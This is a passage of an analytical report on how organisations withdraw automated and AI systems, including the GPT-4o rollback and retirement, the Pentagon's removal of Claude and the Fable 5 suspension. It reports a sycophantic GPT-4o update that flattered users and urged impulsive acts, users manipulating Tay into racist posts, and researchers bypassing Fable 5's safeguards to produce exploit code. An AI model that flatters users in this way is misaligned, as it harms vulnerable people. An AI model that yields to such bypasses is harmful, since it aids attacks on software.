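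In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial in which software built with IBM took orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and restaurant staff went back to taking them. Restaurants could easily switch the software off because an employee with a headset can take an order, and other McDonald's branches had never stopped working that way. The company said it still expected to use automated voice ordering in future.

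### Do firms stop sooner because they pay?

The Knight and Zillow cases seem to support the idea that firms withdraw an automated system quickly when they lose their own money. The pattern is less clear when we include other companies from earlier sections.

| Company | Who bore most of the harm | What the company did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Stopped the faulty orders | 45 minutes |
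| Zillow | Zillow | Closed the programme | Weeks after it paused buying |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff whose jobs it planned to cut | Kept the jobs | About a month |
| Klarna | Customers who got worse service | Hired people, kept the assistant | 15 months after launch |
| United Airlines | United, and passengers with lost bags | Returned to manual baggage handling | About ten years |
| Post Office | Subpostmasters | Kept Horizon | Still in use 23 years after an expert reported defects |

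United is harder to explain, because it bore the maintenance costs itself and still kept the system for ten years. The size of the losses may explain the difference. United expected to save about $1 million a month by stopping, while Zillow's write-down averaged $100 million a month, and Zillow had to report it to shareholders as a single figure. Directors can ignore a small, regular cost for a long time, even when it adds up to more than the cost of abandoning the system.

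Public bodies respond to the same pressure, as Denver's city government did when it ordered its backup baggage system. The Post Office, by contrast, is a state-owned company, and it collected money from subpostmasters because of Horizon's errors. Whether a system's owner is a firm or a government seems to matter less than whether mistakes cost the owner money or bring money in.

Knight's case gives an idea of how much it matters who bears the losses. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's penalty was $12 million, in the first case under a rule on controlling access to markets. Its own trading loss was nearly 40 times that. If other people had borne that loss and Knight had expected to pay only the penalty, it would have had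 far less reason to withdraw the software quickly.

Harm to customers can still affect a firm if the customers are free to leave. Siemiatkowski defended human support as important to Klarna's brand, and a shopper who dislikes Klarna's service can pay another way. Subpostmasters could not run a branch without Horizon, and people on benefits had no alternative either. Commonwealth Bank's staff could not easily leave, but they had a union and knew from their own shifts how many calls were coming in, and the bank reversed the decision that hurt them. Callers who found the bot annoying had no similar body to take up their complaint.

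These comparisons also favour the theory because listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, while many other withdrawals happen quietly. Zillow, for example, had to disclose its $304 million write-down. A private company whose pricing software overcharged each customer by a few dollars would have nothing to write down, and could keep using the software for years without appearing in any study of withdrawals.

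## What remains after a system is switched off?

Firms such as Zillow could judge a withdrawal by the losses it stopped. But some effects of a system outlast it, and the owner may notice them only once the system is gone. A Finnish accounting firm discovered such effects after 2015, when it gave up a program that had rarely made a mistake.

### The task nobody knew about

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm under the pseudonym "AccComp". It had almost 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies, some of which owned a lot of equipment. Finnish companies often write off equipment at one rate in their accounts and another for tax, and an accountant has to keep track of the difference. For example, a hypothetical company might write off a €100,000 machine by €10,000 a year in its accounts but deduct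 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. The machine's remaining value in the accounts would then exceed its remaining value for tax by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two.

The program calculated these differences and filled in the tax forms. Managers dropped it because they wanted a single accounting system for the whole firm. The new system had no such function, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel.

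AccComp's employees no longer knew what the work involved. Before the change, they had told managers which features they wanted, but they couldn't list everything the program did. As a result, nobody recorded the differences for two years, according to the 2018 paper, and the firm found out when balance sheets did not add up. The employee who kept colleagues up to date on the rules had left soon after the decision. AccComp had to hire consultants from the program's supplier to trace the missing sums, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

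These accountants had forgotten how to do the task and also that it existed. The second problem is harder to fix because people can't ask for training in a task they don't know about.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to 25 interviews with 16 people, held between 2016 and 2020. It explains the loss as a loop. A reliable program saves effort, so staff rely on it. Since nothing goes wrong, they become complacent and stop checking its results and keeping up with changes in the law. Their skill fades, which makes the task harder to do by hand, so they rely on the program even more. Managers went through a similar loop. They saw good results and had no obvious reason to insist on training.

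AccComp had the safeguards that experts usually recommend. The program could explain its calculations, the supplier offered courses, and one employee was responsible for passing on the lessons. But the accountants had no reason to read the explanations and rarely opened them. One recalled tuning out during training because the supplier would build any new rule into the software anyway.

The firm did recover. Its accountants could still open old client records in the program, so they copied its forms into Excel and worked out its rules from the results. They also read tax law and consulted colleagues in other departments. Managers made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps. AccComp could relearn the work because the old records and the supplier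 were still available. Canada's government had lost much of its payroll knowledge, along with its pay advisers, before Phoenix failed.

This evidence comes from one firm, and the researchers found the problem by chance while studying something else. Only three of the people interviewed for the first study had used both systems. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the program arrived, so the account of their decline depends on memory. The first paper puts the firm's use of the program at over a decade, and the second puts it at seven years. The faulty balance sheets are stronger evidence than the recollections, because clients and the tax agency noticed them independently.

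### Testing people without the tool

Better evidence on AI comes from studies that measure how people perform once they no longer have it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared bowel examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

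The 19 doctors were experienced, so a decline of this size within months would be alarming. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software. The centres also did many more examinations after the software arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the decline.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz taken without it, while the others scored 67%. The experiment measured how well people learned something new in a short session, so it does not show that AI makes experts forget what they know.

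One of AccComp's accountants was in a similar position to these programmers. She had joined around the time the program arrived and had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. An organisation can therefore become unable to do a task even if none of its employees forgets anything, simply by replacing people who learned the work before automation with people who didn't.

### Decisions that stay in force

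The decisions a system has already made usually stand. In Oregon, as far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, officials did not reopen child welfare investigations they had closed with the help of the screening tool. Most system owners in the study paid no compensation either. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people who had sued over their home care, but nothing to hundreds of others with similar cuts. Idaho's more generous settlement guaranteed that people whose budgets the formula had cut would keep receiving the original amounts.

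An owner can correct old decisions fairly easily if it knows whom they affected and what each person lost. Australia could refund Robodebt payments because it had a record of every debt. If the decisions also led to bankruptcy, illness or family breakdown, the owner first has to decide who was a victim and what caused each loss, as the Netherlands has been doing since 2020.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

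From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims. It was separate from SyRI, which a court in The Hague stopped. According to Frimpong, the tax authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The algorithm was only part of the cause. Officials often demanded back a family's entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

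The government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, regardless of how much the person had lost. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. Officials made a quick first check and then a fuller assessment. They had finished all the full assessments by February 2026, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament. About 60% of recognised victims received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The government had paid out €1.7 billion of this compensation by the end of 2025, which at that average implies about 42,000 recognised victims.

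Many parents compensated as victims of the Dutch benefits scandal may not have been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the process and on internal emails and memos. These sources say at least 20,000 parents were compensated by mistake. At €30,000 each, the total is at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that the mistakes delayed help for real victims, and that the ministry will not ask for the money back.

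The state had a good reason to pay without demanding much proof. It had wrongly treated these parents as fraudsters, and another strict investigation would have repeated the experience. But a flat payment of €30,000 also attracts people with weak claims, and assessing each claim takes time. If the NRC's figure is right, nearly half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. The generous policy therefore also hurt the parents with the most complicated losses, who had to wait behind everyone else.

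Those parents can claim for further damage, such as health problems. In January 2025 a committee advised the government to speed up this stage by simplifying it to two routes with a common set of standard amounts (Tweede Kamer (2026)). One route is a government website. The other is a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which listens to a parent's story and works out a sum from it.

Four in five parents chose the foundation, although it takes about three months to make an offer and the website can make one in as little as a month, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some also had to wait before the foundation started on their case. Moinat's parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cites a newspaper report that put this wait at 180 days. Parents may prefer a person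 who listens to an online form, or they may not trust the government to value the harm it did. Either way, the officials who designed the faster route misjudged what the victims wanted.

In September 2026 the foundation was completing about 300 cases a month, and the government calculated that it needed at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. That implies a backlog of roughly 10,500 cases, which would take until the summer of 2029 at 300 a month. The minister appointed a taskforce, but by October the government expected to miss its target, and she told parliament that each year of delay would cost about €200 million, as Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports. Parents were also claiming penalty payments from the government for late decisions. Even if the government meets the target, the repair will have taken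 longer than the six years the algorithm ran.

Money cannot reverse all of the harm. Frimpong cites more than 1,600 cases in which child protection services removed children from affected families. It is uncertain how many of these removals the scandal caused, because Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the scandal had made removal more likely. The government nevertheless accepted a duty to help these young people after a committee reported on them in 2025. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a progress letter from September, shows that the government was still carrying out the measures it had promised them.

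### PredPol under other names

A customer that abandons a product cannot stop others from using it. Palo Alto, for example, dropped PredPol's predictive policing software, but public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many of which had not disclosed them.

Los Angeles was a more damaging loss, because its police department had helped to develop the software. The department announced in April 2020 that it would stop using PredPol, citing cost. In March 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. Johnson and colleagues date the renaming to one month after Los Angeles stopped, but these dates put it nearly eleven months after. The longer gap weakens the case that the company was reacting to that one decision, though by 2021 a name that referred to "predictive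 policing" had become a disadvantage.

In 2023 SoundThinking, which had been called ShotSpotter until that April, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired its intellectual property as Geolitica prepared to close. SoundThinking already sold software for planning police patrols, based on HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018. Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of PredPol's algorithms.

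Days after news of the deal, The Markup published an analysis of 23,631 predictions the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 1 in 200 matched a crime reported to the police. A city considering SoundThinking's software today would find that analysis only if it knew to search for Geolitica or PredPol. The product may have changed too much since then for the result to apply, but a buyer should know enough to ask. Public registers of algorithms would be more useful if they listed a product's earlier names and owners.

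### Orders to delete a model

A company can also withdraw a product and keep the model behind it. If it trained a face recognition model on photographs it had no right to use, it can delete the photographs and still keep most of their commercial value, because the model works without them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore ordered some companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

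| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to obtain their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition, and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models built with users' photos |
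| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data without their parents' consent | The data and any models built with it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves | Images of shoppers and any models built with them |

The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first offence under its general powers, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering money from offenders. Ordering a company to delete a model is one of the few ways left to stop it profiting from its offence. The Rite Aid order went further than the others and banned the pharmacy chain from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

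Three of these four orders went to companies that had little use left for the model. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt. Everalbum had shut its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a new model trained without the app's photos. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020. The orders may still deter other companies from collecting data illegally, but they are weak evidence that a regulator can force a company to give up a model it depends on.

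Deletion is also hard to verify. Everalbum had to confirm it in a sworn statement. Anyone who lies in such a statement can be prosecuted, but an inspector cannot use it to check that no copy remains. Deleting a model too early may destroy evidence people need. A shopper whom Rite Aid's software wrongly flagged might need the system's records, and perhaps the model, to prove the error in court. A regulator could avoid this by having an independent body hold a sealed copy until the time limit for claims has passed.

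### "AI debris"

Frimpong uses "AI debris" to mean whatever remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. He divides it into six kinds, each with a question an auditor could try to answer. Most of the examples below come from cases in earlier sections, and only the first two are his.

| Kind | Question for the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? | The scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch cabinet |
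| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | In 2021, compensation had reached fewer than half of recognised Dutch victims |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | AccComp's accountants could not |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Michigan kept false fraud findings on file for years after it stopped making them automatically |
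| Procedure | Does the way of working still assume that the system's output exists? | English schools prepared grades for an algorithm, and those grades became final |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? | Dutch parents are waiting for an offer |

The questions are more useful than the labels because one case can fall under several kinds, each needing a different remedy. Retraining staff, for example, would not correct Michigan's records. But the evidence for the six kinds is uneven. Frimpong's other main case is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". He suggests that the tool could have left recruiters with habits that affected how they screened applicants, but grants that nobody has documented this.

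He also proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, numbered from 0 to 12.

| Step | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sets out what would trigger a withdrawal, and records the decision |
| 1 | Preserves the system's outputs, logs and data |
| 2 | Documents what the system was for and how people really used it |
| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses |
| 4 | Checks whether its outputs have contaminated other records |
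| 5 | Looks for routines that still depend on it |
| 6 | Assesses which skills staff have lost |
| 7 | Assesses lost trust and continuing exclusion |
| 8 | Gives people a way to challenge past decisions and obtain redress |
| 9 | Names an officer responsible for the remaining risks |
| 10 | Carries out repairs, such as retraining staff and correcting data |
| 11 | Tells the public what failed and what has changed |
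| 12 | Files the lessons and uses them in future purchases |

Step 1 would have helped in most cases in this section. AccComp's accountants relearned their work from old records. The Dutch government could have identified victims sooner if it had had a reliable record of whom the algorithm selected and what officials did next. Step 1 also conflicts with the FTC's orders unless someone decides which copies to keep, for how long and who may see them.

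Step 6, in which Frimpong suggests interviewing the system's operators and reviewing training gaps and decision quality, comes too late in the list and relies partly on the wrong evidence. AccComp's accountants would have told an interviewer in 2014 that they had nothing to worry about. Managers would probably have discovered the problem while the program was still running if they had asked the accountants to complete one client's tax forms without it.

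The paper reports no trial of the checklist, and Frimpong raises the strongest objection to it. Under steps 1, 3 and 9, an organisation collects evidence of its own failure and names somebody responsible, which could help people sue it. He expects few organisations to do this voluntarily, and those that do may be the ones with the least to hide. He proposes that regulators or large customers require it, with some legal protection for those who report honestly, as in aviation. That protection would need narrow limits. Passengers lose nothing when an airline learns from a pilot's confidential report of a near miss, but a Dutch parent or a Robodebt claimant may need the very records that such a rule would shield.

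## How have deployed AI models been withdrawn so far?

Most large AI models run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can switch a model off for everyone at once. A customer can also stop using a model that the developer still offers to others, and a government can order a developer to stop offering a model or a customer to stop using it. Developers routinely retire old models, usually to move people to newer ones. Only a few withdrawals have a detailed public record, and in those, how long the withdrawal took depended mostly on how much work people had built around the model.

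### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. In November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model that was trained on scientific papers and could write encyclopaedia articles and reviews of research. Scientists posted examples of facts and references it had invented, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

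People had tried both models out of curiosity, and nobody had had time to build a product on either, so withdrawing them caused almost no disruption. The failures were also public, as with the eating disorder chatbot Tessa. A developer has a strong reason to act fast when a model embarrasses it and nobody needs the model, so these cases provide little evidence about withdrawing models in daily use. Meta also left Galactica's trained parameters available to download, so the withdrawal was less complete than it seemed.

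### GPT-4o: a rollback, a return and a retirement

GPT-4o was the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for more than a year after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew some or all of it three times.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter people. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. The Decoder (2025) reported that the rollback was complete for free users by 29 April and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to finish it for paying users that day.

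OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (Willison, 2025). ChatGPT users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had given those marks too much weight in training. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained to earn their approval learns to agree. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it decided to launch the update. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in a small comparison liked it.

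The rollback was simple. OpenAI still had the earlier version, which had served the same people a few days before, whereas Knight Capital had combined old software with new inputs. Few customers could have come to rely on an update that was three days old.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying users. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

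ChatGPT's users wanted GPT-4o back, whereas in most of the campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied, the people affected by an algorithm wanted it removed. ChatGPT's users succeeded for much the same reasons that consumer products are often abandoned quickly. They noticed the change at once, they could complain in public, and the company wanted their money. Their protest is good evidence that they depended on GPT-4o, but weaker evidence that the model was good for them, since the flattering update in April had also pleased the people who tested it.

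OpenAI prepared better for GPT-4o's final retirement. It gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be, so users lost less by leaving GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

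The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people cared. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, and most people use ChatGPT for free. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Several families had sued OpenAI by then, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits among its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced the decision to withdraw the model.

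The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, where users who had grown attached to GPT-4o lost access to it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could still pay to use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and business and education customers could use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Old conversations moved to newer models automatically.

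Fifteen days was also short notice after Altman's promise, although users had known since August that OpenAI wanted to remove the model. In May 2026 the company announced in its release notes that two other models would get longer notice, 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

### Customers who leave

Customers seldom have a reason to announce that they have stopped using a model, and the model stays available to everyone else. Most of the cases that become public are replacements. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reports that two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers were trying to cut their employees' use of its Claude models. Both companies make their own AI tools, so their staff will probably switch models rather than work without one. Most firms that reversed AI customer service plans also kept the software, but McDonald's gave order-taking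 back to its staff.

### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal

The US Department of Defense is the best-documented customer to give up a model, and it could also order other organisations to do the same. In the summer of 2025 it signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and by the following winter the military was using Claude in classified work. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

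An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that these limits had nothing to do with current operations (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). If that is right, the two sides were arguing about military uses of Claude that might come later, not current ones.

The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In court he added that a model with too many restrictions might shut down mid-operation. Anthropic refused to lift its limits because it feared the military could misuse Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who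 once led the military's Project Maven, called the limits "reasonable" and thought language models were not ready for national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

The department had a fair point that it cannot plan an operation around a tool whose maker might object, but it could have ended the contract and bought another model. Instead, on 27 February 2026, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred the military's contractors from doing business with it. He allowed six months to transfer Anthropic's work to another provider. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. McNamee reports that Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban on contractors, and that some defence start-ups dropped Claude immediately.

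### Why removing it took seven months

On 5 March the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately" (Toropin, 2026), but the military, then at war with Iran, kept using Claude. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. McNamee describes Maven as helping to find and rank targets from large amounts of classified data. Scientific American explains that Claude summarised information for the department and could not fire anything itself. Its summaries could still influence what officers decided to strike, so replacing Claude was more than a minor software change.

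The department's continued use of Claude seems inconsistent with calling Anthropic a security risk. Officials could answer that the danger was that Anthropic might refuse in future, and that losing Claude overnight would have caused the same disruption. That would mean the department had no fallback for a tool it was using in a war. One official had conceded to Axios in February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work.

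On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Scientific American quotes an expert saying that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

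The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that developers also expected to lose agents they had built on Claude to search through large amounts of data. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. Its instructions are usually written and tested for one model, and another model may follow them differently. Experienced operators had learned Claude's typical mistakes and would have to learn those of its successor.

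Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the six months ended. Contractors wondered whether to switch to a rival immediately or leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Hegseth had called the decision final, but people who expect an order to be reversed have good reason to put off expensive steps to comply. The six months ended without a settlement.

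Others could comply early, including the Marine Corps, which said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency lost access that month to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work. They apparently lost it because of the dispute over weapons and surveillance, although the model had a quite different use.

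In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on a leaked memo, describes this as earlier than the Pentagon's deadline. But six months from Hegseth's order was 27 August, so contractors may have had longer than the military's offices.

The department missed its target. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago" and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Michael did not explain what the 90% measured, and a tenth of the systems could be much more or less than a tenth of the work.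 Maven was not the last to move, even though it was probably the most sensitive use of Claude. It had a single large contractor with a strong reason to keep its customer.

According to a Korean summary, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The summary attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months, although 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. The removal took a little over seven months, which is fast compared with the other large withdrawals of systems in daily use. Canada, for example, announced in 2018 that it would move away from Phoenix and was still running it eight years later.

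### One model for another

The Pentagon could stop using Claude quickly because OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied replacements that did much the same job, so the work stayed automated. The order also came from a dispute over terms of use, not from a finding that Claude made too many mistakes or harmed anyone. The case is therefore good evidence of how long a large, security-conscious organisation needs to change AI suppliers, but we can learn little from it about whether such an organisation could do without AI.

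The department was becoming more dependent on AI while it removed Claude. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Michael concluded that the department should never have relied on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but it doesn't preserve people's ability to do the work themselves.

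It is hard to know how much the change reduced quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But he was defending his department's decision and comparing newer models with an older one. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the military's general AI platform, such as users being unable to build agents or connect it to email, so this comparison is also weak evidence about the replacement models.

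Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that in August a federal court in California ruled a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

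In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider its ruling. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". By then, a victory for Anthropic could not have prevented the removal. The Pentagon had already paid most of the cost of removing Anthropic's models, and returning to them would have required another round of security approvals.

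### How the government stopped Fable 5 in an evening

The same government stopped another Anthropic model within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity organisations. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received an order to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to both models. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

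Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared people could get round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem, because several weaker models, including competitors', could do the same things. Anthropic also objected that developers could hardly release anything new if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

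Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the models were removed. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted the models back in use. The quick settlement does not show who was right, since the filter may have fixed a serious problem or the problem may always have been small.

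| Withdrawal | Time from the decision to the stop | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About a day for free users | The earlier version |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | 15 days, or 64 inside some business chatbots | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About seven months | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Hours | Anthropic's other models |

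Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers can have built much on it, and they could go back to the models they had used the week before. The government also lost almost nothing by stopping it. At the Pentagon, by contrast, the officials who had to carry out the order would lose their own tools in the middle of a war. An order to switch off a model that the public had used for two years would have been much more disruptive than the order of 12 June, even though Anthropic could have obeyed it just as fast.

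### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

The government's order worked because Anthropic had kept control of the model. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't switch off these copies because they run without any connection to it.

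The file is also easy to copy. Galactica's largest version has 120 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 240 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. When Meta closed the demonstration, it stopped visitors from using Galactica on that website, but it could not have removed the model from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

Meta lost control of another language model, LLaMA, which it offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone posted the parameters publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already running and modifying them. Stanford University modified LLaMA to make Alpaca, and soon closed its demonstration of the model. But Stanford had published the data and code it used, and estimated that making Alpaca had cost less than $600, so anyone with LLaMA's parameters could make it again.

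The developer of an open model can't fully roll it back either. It could publish a corrected version, and many users would install it, but anyone who preferred a flattering version could keep it, and so could anyone who wanted to use a dangerous version to do harm. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, which offers training in AI for business, slightly overstated the problem when he said after the GPT-4o episode that with an open model "you can't roll these things back".

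Governments and companies can still make an open-weight model harder to use. Websites can delete their copies, cloud companies can stop renting out access to it, and a government can forbid its own agencies and contractors to run it. These measures work on people who obey rules or want convenience, but have the least effect on criminals and hostile states, who are often the reason for wanting a recall.

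Some users benefit when a developer cannot recall a model. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's parameters, the people who missed it could have kept using it. The Pentagon feared that a supplier might cut off its access to a model during an operation, but no supplier could do this if the model ran on the Pentagon's own computers.

### Would removing Chinese models take years?

Some American politicians want to act before companies come to depend on open-weight models from China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. According to the report, American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool. They call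 the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

The three companies show that well-known firms use Chinese models, but none of them has had to stop, so they are not evidence that stopping would be hard. A company that runs an unmodified model behind a standard programming interface might replace it in weeks, though it would have to test the new one and perhaps pay more. A company that has trained the model further on its own data would need longer, but it could reuse that data to train a different model. The Pentagon needed seven months despite its slow approvals and a war, so "years" seems too long for most single companies.

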